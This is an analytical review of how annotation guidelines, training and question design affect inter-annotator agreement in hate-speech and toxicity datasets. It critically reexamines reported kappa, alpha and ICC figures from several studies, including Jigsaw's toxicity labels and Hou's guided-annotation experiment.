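Training helps annotators apply guidelines, but disagreement can also show that the guidelines need to change. *Hate-Speech Detection in Roman-Urdu* (Khan, Shahzad and Malik, 2021) describes a typical procedure for tweets in Urdu written with Latin letters. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the tweets and each drafted guidelines. The researchers compared the labels, combined the drafts and repeated the process a few times to raise agreement.

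The finished guidelines pair each rule with an example. Statements that give information about a subject, such as "Ethiopian people are poor", are neutral, while hostile statements that portray a community negatively, such as "Afghans are terrorists", are not. These examples settle many cases, but an annotator would still have to decide whether "the refugees will live off our money" is more like the first or the second.

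In the final test, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.87 when separating hostile from neutral posts (500 posts) and 0.71 when separating hateful from merely offensive posts (100 posts). The second score is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.89, and the annotators agreed on only 15 of the 24 posts that at least one of them called hateful. One annotator also co-wrote the paper, so the test does not show how well a newcomer could use the guidelines. Khan and colleagues give no kappa for the first draft when they describe the revisions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

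*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) reports annotator agreement before and after a revision of the guidelines. Ten professional annotators labelled entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, as hate, offensive, neutral or civilised. In the first round, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 61.2 out of 100. The researchers found that annotators had marked many insulting texts as neutral, apparently because they agreed with what the texts said. They discarded every label and wrote fuller guidelines with many borderline examples. In the second round, the ICC was 91.2.

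The ICC estimates how much of the variation in labels comes from differences between texts rather than between annotators. It is designed for numerical ratings, so these scores depend on how the researchers turned four categories into numbers. One version of the ICC measures the reliability of a single annotator's labels, and another, which gives higher values, measures the reliability of the average of several annotators' labels. If the scores are for averages of three annotators, the single-annotator values would be about 0.34 and 0.78, which would still be a large gain.

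No group repeated the Turkish task with the old guidelines, so practice could explain some of the rise. But practice alone seems to do little to raise agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long period of annotation work. They became faster, but alpha rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose slightly among experts and not at all among the others.

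The same study compared each person's earlier and later labels and found an average alpha of only 0.44. People who often change their own answers can't agree reliably with anyone else, so some disagreement between annotators comes from inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion.

Other reported gains are harder to interpret. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), people who knew Myanmar's politics well labelled posts in pairs, and average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. These are raw percentages, which would also rise if later batches contained fewer hateful posts.

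In a pilot reported in *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), annotators sorted 500 hateful texts into types, such as stereotypes and conspiracy theories, and at first disagreed substantially. After discussions that led to written guidelines, agreement exceeded 0.9. The final score appears to come from the same 500 texts, so annotators may have remembered what the group had decided. The score shows that these annotators could reach a consensus, but not that another team could reach the same one from the guidelines.

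A better test is to give the finished guidelines to new people. In *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023), two researchers and a lexicographer revised their guidelines until alpha reached 0.80. Annotators from an outside company then used the guidelines, and alpha averaged 0.71 on samples that the first group had also labelled, so most of the agreement carried over. Some drop was likely anyway, because alpha varies by chance between rounds and a team that stops once it reaches a target tends to stop after a round that scored high by chance.

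A change of annotator can affect agreement much more. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that three experienced annotators agreed 62% of the time on whether a text was stigmatising. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The experienced annotators had probably come to share a standard for stigma that the guidelines did not fully express.

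Agreement can also fall when the team stays the same. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Alpha rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three sets of texts as the researchers revised the guidelines, then fell to 0.310 on the fourth. The researchers found that one annotator had been inconsistent throughout, a problem that better guidelines would not have fixed. The inconsistency was worst towards the end of each set, perhaps because of fatigue. The sharpest rise in alpha followed a decision to limit the task to controversial content, so part of the improvement may have come from an easier task.

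### Why scores from different projects cannot be ranked

Ranking these projects by agreement is not a safe way to tell which had the best guidelines, because even changing the number of labels can raise or lower agreement. When the enthymeme researchers merged three labels into two, alpha fell from 0.100 to 0.018 for the first set but rose from 0.412 to 0.454 for the third. Merging labels removes some disagreements, but it also raises the agreement expected by chance.

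*MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican videos, has a kappa of 0.416 for three labels and 0.514 for a finer set. The version of kappa used counts near misses as partial agreement, which may be why the finer set has the higher score even though it looks harder to label.

The choice of posts matters as much. Röttger and colleagues selected disputed tweets, which tends to lower agreement. Khan and colleagues searched for hashtags likely to attract abuse, and about 80% of their test sample was hostile. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used tweets representative of a whole day on Twitter, so few of them were hateful, which tends to lower kappa. When its annotators also looked for scams, they agreed on more than 97% of tweets, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages.

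Projects also differ in how much annotators talk to one another. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 13 with annotator training, 12 with meetings only to resolve disagreements, and 10 with meetings to refine the guidelines. Agreement scores measured after such meetings reflect both the discussion and the guidelines.

Readers often cannot tell how much training or discussion lies behind an agreement score. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Only 18.7% of the tasks came with information about annotator training, and 34.1% with published guidelines. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech were not systematically better at reporting these details. Some annotators may have received training that the papers did not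 mention.

Many papers also leave out agreement scores, and probably not at random. Teams have more reason to publish a good score than a poor one, which they may leave out or try to improve by revising the guidelines. Published scores therefore probably overstate what a first attempt with detailed guidelines would achieve. Low scores can also come from labels that never reach the finished dataset. Dencker and colleagues, for example, excluded English tweets on which three annotators gave three different answers, and in the Twitter study, the first author reviewed every tweet that anyone had labelled hateful.

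The larger projects also lacked a group that labelled the same posts without guidelines, so their scores can't show whether guidelines improved agreement. A kappa of 0.50 is lower than 0.78, but it would be a considerable improvement if the same annotators would have scored 0.20 without guidelines.

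## Is it better to ask one broad question or to split the judgement into parts?

Researchers have not shown that either approach reliably produces more agreement between annotators. Projects that ask one broad question, such as whether a post is toxic, usually collect several answers per post and can use the share of yes answers as a score. Other projects ask narrower questions, such as which group a post targets and whether it contains a threat, and combine the answers afterwards. In the most direct comparison, a pilot study with 15 comments, splitting the judgement produced more agreement, but two comments could account for the difference. The clearer benefit of splitting is that it shows what annotators disagree about.

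### Jigsaw's broad question

The best-known broad question comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion", a definition Garg and colleagues later adopted. The paper used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic.

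This definition makes the labels guided, but it is short and leaves a great deal to the annotator's judgement. Annotators can judge whether a comment would drive people away without knowing which groups the law protects or what counts as incitement. The definition is less clear about whose reaction matters. Dixon and colleagues write "you", while a later Jigsaw paper has "someone". A person who is hard to offend might answer no for themselves and yes for someone else. These wordings may be paraphrases of the instructions, so the annotators may not have seen this difference.

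Jigsaw staff had already worked with the Wikimedia Foundation on a narrower question, whether a comment contains a personal attack. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowd workers label each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments. Most workers agreed that a comment was an attack for only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments, so the researchers added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, where the figure was 16.9%. Workers had to pass a ten-question test and keep getting at least 70% of hidden test questions right, which excluded about the worst 2% of workers. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45.

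Wulczyn and colleagues used the disagreement rather than trying to remove it. They trained some classifiers on the majority label and others on the label share, so that a comment that seven of ten workers called an attack counted as 0.7 rather than 1. Training on shares naturally improved predictions of shares, raising the rank correlation between predicted and actual shares from 0.59 to 0.68 for the best type of classifier. It also slightly improved predictions of the majority's answer. Majority labels don't distinguish a 6–4 vote from a 10–0 vote, so a classifier trained only on them never learns that the comments differ.

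Jigsaw later applied its toxicity question to Civil Comments, a much larger collection. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments from online forums. Annotators chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and also answered questions about subtypes of toxicity. About 8% of the comments counted as toxic. Each comment's published score is the share of its annotators who called it toxic, presumably by choosing either "Very Toxic" or "Toxic". According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, classifiers were meant to learn to predict the probability that an individual finds a comment toxic.

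The share of annotators who call a comment toxic is a less precise measure when fewer people rate the comment. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, found that the number of annotators per comment ranged from 3 to 4,936. They point out that one toxic vote out of three gives a score of 0.33, while 100 out of 1,000 gives 0.10, although the comment with the higher score may not be more toxic. The 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider pool of annotators runs from about 1% to 91% in the first case and from about 8% to 12% in the second.

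Scores also depend on who the annotators are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* tested Perspective, Jigsaw's public service for scoring comments. When Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of participants agreed. If the score accurately predicted this group's votes, about 90% would have agreed. Perspective's scores may have been wrong, or its training labels may have come from people with different standards.

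Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have used it as a measurement tool, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for such research.

### Did Jigsaw find that broader guidelines raise agreement?

Garg and colleagues write that Jigsaw's team found more annotators could agree about toxicity when the guideline was more generic. This would be useful evidence for asking one broad question, but a measurement that supports it is hard to find.

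Dixon and colleagues, whom the survey cites for the labelling scheme, define toxicity but do not compare guidelines or report an agreement score. Borkan and colleagues do not compare guidelines either. The closest thing to a test is in the Wikipedia study of personal attacks, where Wulczyn and colleagues tried several versions of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement. They do not give scores for the rejected versions or say that the chosen version was the broadest.

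Garg and colleagues also link to a Jigsaw web page about toxicity, so the claim may reflect Jigsaw's own account of its experience. Without figures comparing labels for the same comments under a broad and a narrow guideline, nobody can tell how large the difference was or whether it was more than chance.

A broad question may produce more agreement, because people who cannot agree whether a comment is an insult, a threat or hate speech may still agree that it is toxic. Korre and colleagues also got their most consistent agreement, though it was still low, from the two broadest terms. But it is equally plausible that narrow questions produce more agreement, because they leave less room for interpretation. For example, people can more easily agree on whether a comment mentions Muslims than on whether it would make someone leave a discussion.

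### Eighty-one kinds of hate speech

Borkan and colleagues took a small step towards splitting the judgement by asking about subtypes. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) goes further by replacing toxicity with a set of separate attributes. In *A Hierarchically-Labeled Portuguese Hate Speech Dataset*, Fortuna, Rocha da Silva and colleagues (2019) used both a yes-or-no question and a detailed set of categories on the same 5,668 tweets.

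For the yes-or-no question, 18 information science students volunteered, and three of them labelled each tweet as hate speech or not. Fleiss' kappa was 0.17. The written guidelines they received were very brief, with three labelled examples and a question asking whether each tweet contained hate speech "according to your opinion". The task was therefore close to an unguided one, and the score is close to the 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues later found among people giving personal opinions.

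A researcher in hate speech detection with training in social psychology developed the detailed scheme by reading the tweets and adding a category whenever a new target appeared. The final scheme has 81 categories in a hierarchy, with "hate speech" at the top, types such as sexism, racism and homophobia below it, and more specific targets below those. A tweet can belong to several categories, and it also belongs to every category above them. For example, hatred of fat women counts as hatred of women and of fat people, and therefore also as sexism and as hatred based on people's bodies.

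The same researcher labelled all the tweets, and another annotator labelled 500 of them. Cohen's kappa for the whole scheme was 0.72, but agreement varied widely between categories.

| Category | Kappa | Tweets chosen by the researcher | Tweets chosen by the other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbians | 0.88 | 59 | 53 |
| Refugees | 0.76 | 13 | 13 |
| Sexism | 0.67 | 134 | 104 |
| Hate speech of any kind | 0.57 | 245 | 213 |
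| Racism | 0.50 | 18 | 13 |
| Ugly women | 0.28 | 24 | 4 |

The students' 0.17 is best compared with 0.57, because both measure agreement on whether a tweet is hate speech at all. The higher score of 0.72 also counts agreement about targets, which are often easy to identify. Agreement about lesbians as a target, for instance, may be high because the researchers searched Twitter for slurs against them. The kappa of 0.57 implies that the two annotators disagreed about hate speech on roughly 107 of the 500 tweets.

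Even the gap between 0.17 and 0.57 can't be attributed to the detailed scheme, because the annotators and the tweets also changed. Fortuna and colleagues attribute the low score to the students' lack of expertise, and one of the two people who used the hierarchy had invented it. The researcher labelled 49% of the 500 tweets as hate speech, compared with 22% of the whole dataset, and more balanced labels tend to raise kappa. A fair test would have given some students the hierarchy and some experts the yes-or-no question, on the same tweets.

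The detailed scheme did show where the two annotators differed. The researcher put 24 tweets in the category for ugly women, and the other annotator put only four there. If all four were among the researcher's 24, kappa would be 0.276, which matches the unrounded figure. So they probably had the same kind of tweet in mind but disagreed about how clear the insult had to be. A project could respond by writing a rule for that category, whereas a low agreement score for hate speech as a whole would not show which part of the guidelines needed work.

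### The Maltese pilot

*Annotating for Hate Speech* reports a better-controlled comparison. The researchers wanted to avoid asking annotators what counts as hate speech, because people set the threshold in different places. They drew on Cortese's scale, which runs from unintentional discrimination to deliberate insults, then incitement to hatred, and finally incitement to violence. Two people can agree on where a comment belongs on this scale even if they disagree about where hate speech begins.

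Their scheme consists of smaller questions:

1. Is the attitude of the comment positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? If an individual, is it because of that person's membership of a group? Which group?
3. How does the comment express the attitude? Annotators can choose several answers from derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat.
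4. If there is a suggestion, does it call for violence?

The researchers divided 24 people, mostly academics and students, into two groups of 12 with a similar balance of ages and genders. One group labelled 15 comments as hate speech or not, using the definition in Malta's Criminal Code. The other group answered the smaller questions about the same comments. To compare the groups, they turned each set of smaller answers into a yes or no, counting a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority group or its members, and contained a suggestion or a threat.

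| | One yes-or-no question | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa, as reported | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa, as reported | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The names of the two kappas seem to be swapped. With two labels, Randolph's kappa assumes that people would agree by chance 50% of the time, whichever label they favour. Agreement of 76.8% therefore gives (0.768 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.54, and agreement of 84.6% gives 0.69. These are the figures reported as Fleiss' kappa. But with two labels, Fleiss' kappa can't be higher than Randolph's, because its estimate of chance agreement is at least 50%. The true Fleiss' kappas are therefore probably 0.48 and 0.58, the figures reported as Randolph's. Splitting the judgement would still give higher agreement, but the difference in Fleiss' kappa would be 0.10 rather than 0.15.

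A difference of this size is weak evidence with only 15 comments. If 12 people split evenly on a comment, 45% of the possible pairs agree. If they all agreed instead, the average over all 15 comments would rise by 3.6 percentage points. Two such changes would account for nearly all of the 7.8-point gain. The researchers also chose the comments to cover five types, including three that were deliberately ambiguous, so an ordinary sample might give a different result. They called for tests on larger and more varied samples.

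The people who answered the smaller questions agreed fairly well about a comment's attitude and target but far less about how it expressed the attitude. In informal discussions afterwards, the researchers attributed this to inexperience in telling the different ways of expressing attitude apart. Some annotators also admitted being tempted to call a comment negative because they disagreed with it. An annotator's own politics can therefore affect the answer even to a question about attitude, which seems simpler than one about hate.

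### One post under both approaches

The sentence "the refugees will live off our money", from Ross and colleagues, shows how this can happen. One of its two readers, here called Ruth, sees only an unfair complaint, while the other, Tom, sees refugees described as parasites. They might answer as follows.

| Question | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Is it likely to make someone leave a discussion? | No | Yes |
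| What is the attitude? | Negative | Negative |
| Who is the target? | Refugees | Refugees |
| How does it express the attitude? | Generalisation | Generalisation, stereotyping, insult |
| Does it contain a suggestion or threat? | No | No |

With the broad question, the post gets a score of 0.5, which shows that Ruth and Tom disagree but not why. With the smaller questions, they agree about the attitude and the target but disagree about whether the sentence is a stereotype and an insult.

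The Maltese rule then gives both sets of answers the same final label, not hate speech, because neither Ruth nor Tom sees a suggestion or a threat. Tom may still think the sentence is hateful, but the rule does not count his reason. If the project had decided that insulting a minority group is enough for hate speech, Ruth's answers would produce a no and Tom's a yes, just as with the broad question. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the rule for combining answers, which the researchers chose and the annotators never had to interpret.

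The same rule doesn't resolve disagreements over other posts. One of the Maltese comments complains that the country "has not got the room to keep receiving these people". Ruth might read this as a statement about space and Tom as a suggestion to turn migrants away, and the final label depends on which reading is used. A written rule about implied suggestions could settle this, but a project could add such a detailed guideline to a broad question just as well.

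More questions also create more opportunities to disagree. If two annotators agree 90% of the time on each of four questions, and their disagreements are unrelated, all four answers will match only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The combined label can match more often, because many disagreements do not affect it. Researchers who use the individual answers, for instance to study stereotypes, do not get that benefit. They also have to pay for the extra annotation time, which usually means fewer annotators per post.

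Splitting the judgement into parts lets a project change its definition of toxicity later without labelling everything again. If a legal team wants only incitement and a moderation team also wants insults, both can apply their own rules to the same answers. With one broad question, they would have to accept whatever threshold each annotator had in mind.

### Three labels for the same post

Asking more questions does not help much if each one is as open to interpretation as the original. Arhin and colleagues took 100 posts from each of three datasets and labelled them again themselves. They gave each post three labels (offensive, normal or undecided each time):

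- **Strict:** offensive if it contains any word on the annotator's own mental list of offensive words.
- **Relaxed:** based on whether the annotator can think of situations in which the post would be toxic or normal, whoever wrote it.
- **In-group:** based on how the post would come across if its author belonged to the group it is about.

The researchers expected these labels to raise agreement by making the context clearer. The table shows the share of posts on which all annotators gave the same answer. HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) are collections of posts with labels for offensive content, and the Jigsaw posts are from Civil Comments.

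| Source of posts | Original labels | Strict | Relaxed | In-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 62% | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| SBIC | 75% | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| Jigsaw | 71% | 82% | 64% | 65% |

Agreement rose in only one of the nine comparisons, for strict labels on the Jigsaw posts. Even there, 96 of the 100 posts ended up labelled normal, so people could agree on most of them by chance.

These percentages make agreement on the new labels look somewhat worse by comparison, because a larger group is less likely to be unanimous. Three people originally labelled each HateXplain post, and five relabelled it. When three people choose between two labels and are not unanimous, one of the three pairs still agrees, so 62% unanimity means that pairs agreed about 75% of the time. For five people, 61% unanimity means that pairs agreed between 77% and 84% of the time, ignoring the few undecided answers.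 Strict labels may therefore have slightly raised agreement on these posts. The SBIC comparison is probably fairer, because only three people relabelled those posts. Agreement there fell for all three kinds of label.

The definitions help explain the poor results. The strict label depends on a mental list that can differ from person to person, and the guidelines tie the relaxed label to the annotator's values. Asking for both relaxed and in-group labels added little, because after majority voting the two matched on 96% to 100% of the posts in each dataset.

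The strict labels did measure something different. On the SBIC posts, they matched the original labels only 54% of the time but matched Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, 83% of the time. Detoxify matched the original labels on only 56% of posts. One likely reason is that the strict rule and the classifier both respond to offensive words, while many SBIC posts are cruel jokes that contain none. A project that adopted the strict label because it was easier to apply would miss those jokes.

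Arhin and colleagues also tested whether people labelled the SBIC posts the same way when they repeated the task at least a week later. Two people who used a single label were consistent 91% of the time on average, and three who used the new labels were consistent 86% to 89% of the time. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers still favour several labels, because developers could choose the one that suits their context.

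### Building a scale from several answers

A fixed rule turns several answers into a yes or no, while a statistical model can turn them into a position on a scale and adjust for some annotators being stricter than others. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applies this approach to hate speech.

Rasch models come from educational testing. A student's chance of answering an exam question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the model estimates both from everyone's answers. "Faceted" versions add other influences, such as the severity of an examiner. For hate speech, the post takes the place of the student, each question about it (or item) takes the place of an exam question, and the annotator takes the place of the examiner. With yes-or-no items, the model can be written as:

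log(p / (1 − p)) = hatefulness of the post − extremity of the item + strictness of the annotator

Here p is the probability that the annotator says yes. An item is extreme if only very hateful posts usually get a yes, so a question about calls for violence would be more extreme than one about insults. For items with a rating scale, the model also estimates how hard it is to move from each point on the scale to the next.

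Suppose a post has a hatefulness of 1, the insult item an extremity of 0 and the violence item an extremity of 3. The model then predicts these chances of a yes:

| Annotator | Strictness | Insults a group | Calls for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 50% | 5% |
| Average | 0 | 73% | 12% |
| Strict | 1 | 88% | 27% |

The lenient and strict annotators will often give different answers about this post, which lowers kappa and alpha. But the model accounts for the fact that a yes from the lenient annotator is stronger evidence of hatefulness than a yes from the strict one. If strictness is the only difference between them, enough answers from either would lead to an estimate of about 1. Hayes and Krippendorff would count a steady difference between annotators as unreliability, whereas a faceted Rasch model estimates the difference and subtracts it.

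The model can't distinguish a strict annotator from one who happened to get nastier posts unless the two labelled some of the same posts or are linked through posts they share with other annotators. This overlap isn't needed if the project assigned posts at random.

The adjustment works only for the kind of disagreement that the model describes. It gives each annotator a single level of strictness, but someone may be strict about racism and lenient about sexism. It also can't correct for people who give different answers to the same post on different days, although collecting more answers reduces the effect. Researchers can remove annotators whose answers fit the model badly, but a bad fit may come from an unusual point of view rather than carelessness.

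The items must also form a single scale, on which posts that get a yes to extreme items usually get a yes to milder ones. A politely worded proposal to drive out a minority could break this pattern by scoring high on incitement and low on insults. The model might then place it near the middle of the scale, beside crude but much less dangerous posts. Keeping the separate answers as well as the combined score would let users find polite but dangerous posts.

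Finally, strictness is relative to the other annotators in the project. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants, with other factors held constant. This is a difference of about 0.5 on the strictness scale above. If a project recruits more LGBTQ+ annotators, its average annotator becomes stricter, so the meaning of a score of 1 changes slightly. Scores can therefore be compared between projects only if the projects share some annotators or posts.

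## How closely do guided and unguided labels match?

In the refugee-tweet experiment, Ross and colleagues found a correlation of 0.895 between the shares of guided and unguided people who called each tweet hate speech. Other evidence suggests a looser match. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Xinmeng Hou reports kappas of 0.40 or less between guided and unguided annotators, lower than the kappa between two unguided annotators. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found that people answer differently when asked what a comment contains than when asked whether it breaks a rule. Both studies have weaknesses, but they give good reasons to be careful about reusing labels collected for another purpose.

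### A rule about direction and aggression

Hou wanted to stop annotators from marking casual swearing and African American English as toxic. The test used 400 tweets, which Hou describes as a random sample from the collection Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. Hou expected most of them to be fairly easy to label, unlike the disputed tweets that Röttger and colleagues had picked from the same collection.

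Two graduate students, one in marketing and one in linguistics, labelled the tweets without guidance. They answered the question "Is the tweet toxic or offensive?" with a 1 or a 0. Two other linguistics students had five hours of training and then applied a rule with two parts:

- **Direction:** 1 if the tweet explicitly targets other people, and 0 if it is about the writer or refers to others only indirectly, as irony often does.
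- **Aggression:** a score built from the tweet's wording. Slurs, insults and swear words are worth one point. Features that strengthen an attack, such as commands and rhetorical questions, are worth half a point but count for nothing on their own. Each type of wording counts only once. A score up to 1 is mild aggression, and anything higher is intense.

A tweet is toxic only if its direction is 1 and it is at least mildly aggressive. If someone swears about their own bad luck, the tweet scores a point for aggression but is not toxic, because it targets nobody else.

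A label that follows this rule can differ widely from a reader's own judgement. The sentence "the refugees will live off our money" refers to a group, so its direction is probably 1. But it contains no slur or swear word, and the rule treats an unfair claim as aggressive only if something else in the tweet strengthens it. Ruth and Tom, the two imagined readers of this sentence, might therefore both label it non-toxic, even though Tom thinks it describes refugees as parasites. They could disagree only if one of them counted it as "controversial content", a vaguer category that also earns a point.

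| Annotators compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two unguided | 76.5% | 0.52 |
| Two guided | 92.5% | 0.75 |
| Unguided marketing student and each guided annotator | 66.8% and 66.3% | 0.30 and 0.29 |
| Unguided linguistics student and each guided annotator | 75.8% and 76.3% | 0.39 and 0.40 |

The guided annotators agreed more on aggression (kappa 0.84) than on direction, meaning whether a tweet targets someone (kappa 0.59). One annotator explained that direction could be labeled either way when a tweet had several sentences. The detailed scoring table covered only aggression, which may be why agreement on direction was lower even though it sounds simpler to judge.

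A guided and an unguided annotator agreed less often than two unguided annotators did. If the rule had only made people more careful, the mixed pair should have agreed at least as often. Hou concludes from this that guided and unguided annotation follow entirely different logic.

That conclusion is too strong, because in most of the disagreements the guided annotator called the tweet toxic and the unguided student did not. The published percentages and kappas imply that, of the 400 tweets, the unguided marketing student called 216 toxic and the unguided linguistics student 266, while the guided annotators called 325 and 329 toxic. The table compares the unguided students with the guided annotator who called 325 tweets toxic, and its counts are also derived from the published figures.

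| | Marketing student | Linguistics student |
|---|---|---|
| Both said toxic | 204 | 247 |
| Only the guided annotator said toxic | 121 | 78 |
| Only the unguided student said toxic | 12 | 19 |
| Both said non-toxic | 63 | 56 |

The guided annotator labeled 325 tweets toxic, including 204 of the 216 that the marketing student labeled toxic. Across all four guided–unguided pairs, the guided annotator chose the toxic label in 87% of disagreements. So the rule mainly lowered the threshold for calling a tweet toxic.

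Kappa is sensitive to such a difference in threshold. Even if the guided annotator had labeled toxic every tweet that the marketing student did, kappa could not have exceeded 0.43, because the guided annotator labeled so many more tweets toxic. For the linguistics student, the limit was 0.63. The observed values of 0.30 and 0.39 are well below these limits, so the guided and unguided annotators also differed in which tweets they chose, not just in how many, though their choices overlapped far more than the kappas alone suggest.

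By contrast, a consistent difference in threshold does not affect a correlation, and Ross and colleagues calculated theirs from group averages rather than individual answers. The 0.895 and the 0.30 therefore measure different things, and both could be accurate for the same posts.

The extra toxic labels are surprising, since Hou designed the rule to keep harmless language from being labeled toxic. One reason for them is that the direction test excluded few tweets. The guided annotators judged roughly 88% of tweets to be aimed at other people, an estimate based on the agreement figures. A tweet then got an aggression point for almost any insult or swear word, however the writer used it. One guided annotator took the scoring to mean that a phrase is aggressive if some people see it that way.

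### What two annotators per condition can support

These four people would probably show the same pattern on another sample of tweets. With 400 tweets, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.1, and the gap between 0.52 and 0.75 is larger than sampling error would normally produce. It is much harder to say whether four other people would show the pattern.

The two unguided students labeled 54% and 66.5% of tweets toxic, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. The guided annotators' average was 21.5 points higher than the unguided students' average. If we treat the four people as a sample of possible annotators, a 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −5 to 48 points, so the rule could have had a very large effect on labels or none.

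The groups also differed in background. Both guided annotators studied linguistics, and one had worked with a collection of African American English. The marketing student found many tweets in that dialect hard to understand and gave a confidence rating of 2 out of 5. The unguided linguistics student gave a 3, and the guided annotators gave 4 and 4.5. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how well the annotators understood the tweets rather than from what they considered toxic.

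The fairest comparison is between the unguided linguistics student and the guided annotators, who had a similar education. The kappas between them, 0.39 and 0.40, are still lower than the 0.52 between the unguided students. But this comparison depends on one unguided person, whose personal threshold for toxicity could account for much of the difference.

The guided annotators may not have worked fully independently, since one mentioned a group discussion that brought out other interpretations. They also spent seven and eight hours labelling, while the unguided students spent about four. A careful unguided annotator with as much time might have chosen different labels.

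Hou's experiment shows that a detailed rule can change which posts annotators label toxic, even as it raises agreement among them. It can't show how large the change typically is.

### Labels that agree less often than chance

Hou also compared all four annotators' labels with the tweets' original labels. Raw agreement was 51% and 62% for the two unguided students and 75% and 77% for the two guided annotators, but all four kappas were slightly negative, between −0.09 and −0.04. Hou says the original annotators were given vague instructions and left to their own judgement.

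However, the original workers did have guidance. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) gave them a definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it. The researchers asked them to consider context and told them that a single word, however offensive, did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. At least three workers then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. A comparison with these labels therefore compares two kinds of guidance, at least for hate speech.

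Agreement of 75% can be worse than chance when most tweets are labeled toxic. Hou's figures imply that 93% of the original labels and 81% of one guided annotator's labels were "toxic", and labels assigned at random at these rates would match on 77% of tweets. Of the 300 tweets on which the actual labels matched, 299 were labeled toxic and one was labeled non-toxic.

Hou also reports negative values for Gwet's AC1, which lopsided labels affect much less, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* confirms. These values are exactly what Fleiss' kappa would be for these data, whereas the formula for AC1 gives values from about 0.20 to 0.71. The reported values are therefore not independent support for the first statistic, although Hou treats them as further evidence of disagreement.

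The original labels, as Hou used them, marked only 27 of the 400 tweets non-toxic. Such lopsided labels can explain why kappa is low, but the values are negative because each of the four new annotators called tweets toxic more often among those 27 than among the other 373.

| Annotator | Said toxic: 27 "non-toxic" tweets | Said toxic: 373 "toxic" tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided, marketing | 70% | 53% |
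| Unguided, linguistics | 81% | 65% |
| Guided, first | 96% | 80% |
| Guided, second | 89% | 82% |

Four people with different instructions would be unlikely to all find the supposedly harmless tweets more toxic. A mistake in handling the original labels would explain this result. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *hate speech offensive*, lists the codes as 0 for hate speech, 1 for offensive language and 2 for neither. Hou's annotators used 0 for non-toxic and 1 for toxic. If the analysis also treated the original 0 as non-toxic, the tweets labelled as hate speech would have ended up in the non-toxic group.

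The sample's make-up fits this explanation. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, reports that the dataset contains 1,430 hateful, 19,190 offensive and 4,163 other tweets. Counting hateful and offensive tweets as toxic makes 83% of the dataset toxic. A random sample of 400 would then contain about 333 toxic tweets, and almost never as many as 373. Mistakenly counting every code except 0 as toxic gives 94%, or about 377 tweets in the sample. If Hou sampled only from the hateful and offensive tweets, the same mistake would give 93%, or about 372.

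The published figures can't prove this explanation. The confusion matrices in Hou's appendix, which show how pairs of annotators labelled the same tweets, cover only the new annotations, not the original labels. Still, the explanation fits so well that the negative kappas should not count as evidence that guided and unguided labels conflict.

The possible mistake also affects Hou's experiment with automatic detectors. Hou trained two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on 2,438 tweets with the original labels. Hou also trained them on 1,942 posts that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had labelled using the rule. GPT-4's labels were a reasonable substitute for trained people's labels, since its kappas with the two guided annotators on the 400 tweets were 0.53 and 0.61. Without the rule, its kappas with the unguided students were only 0.20 and 0.28.

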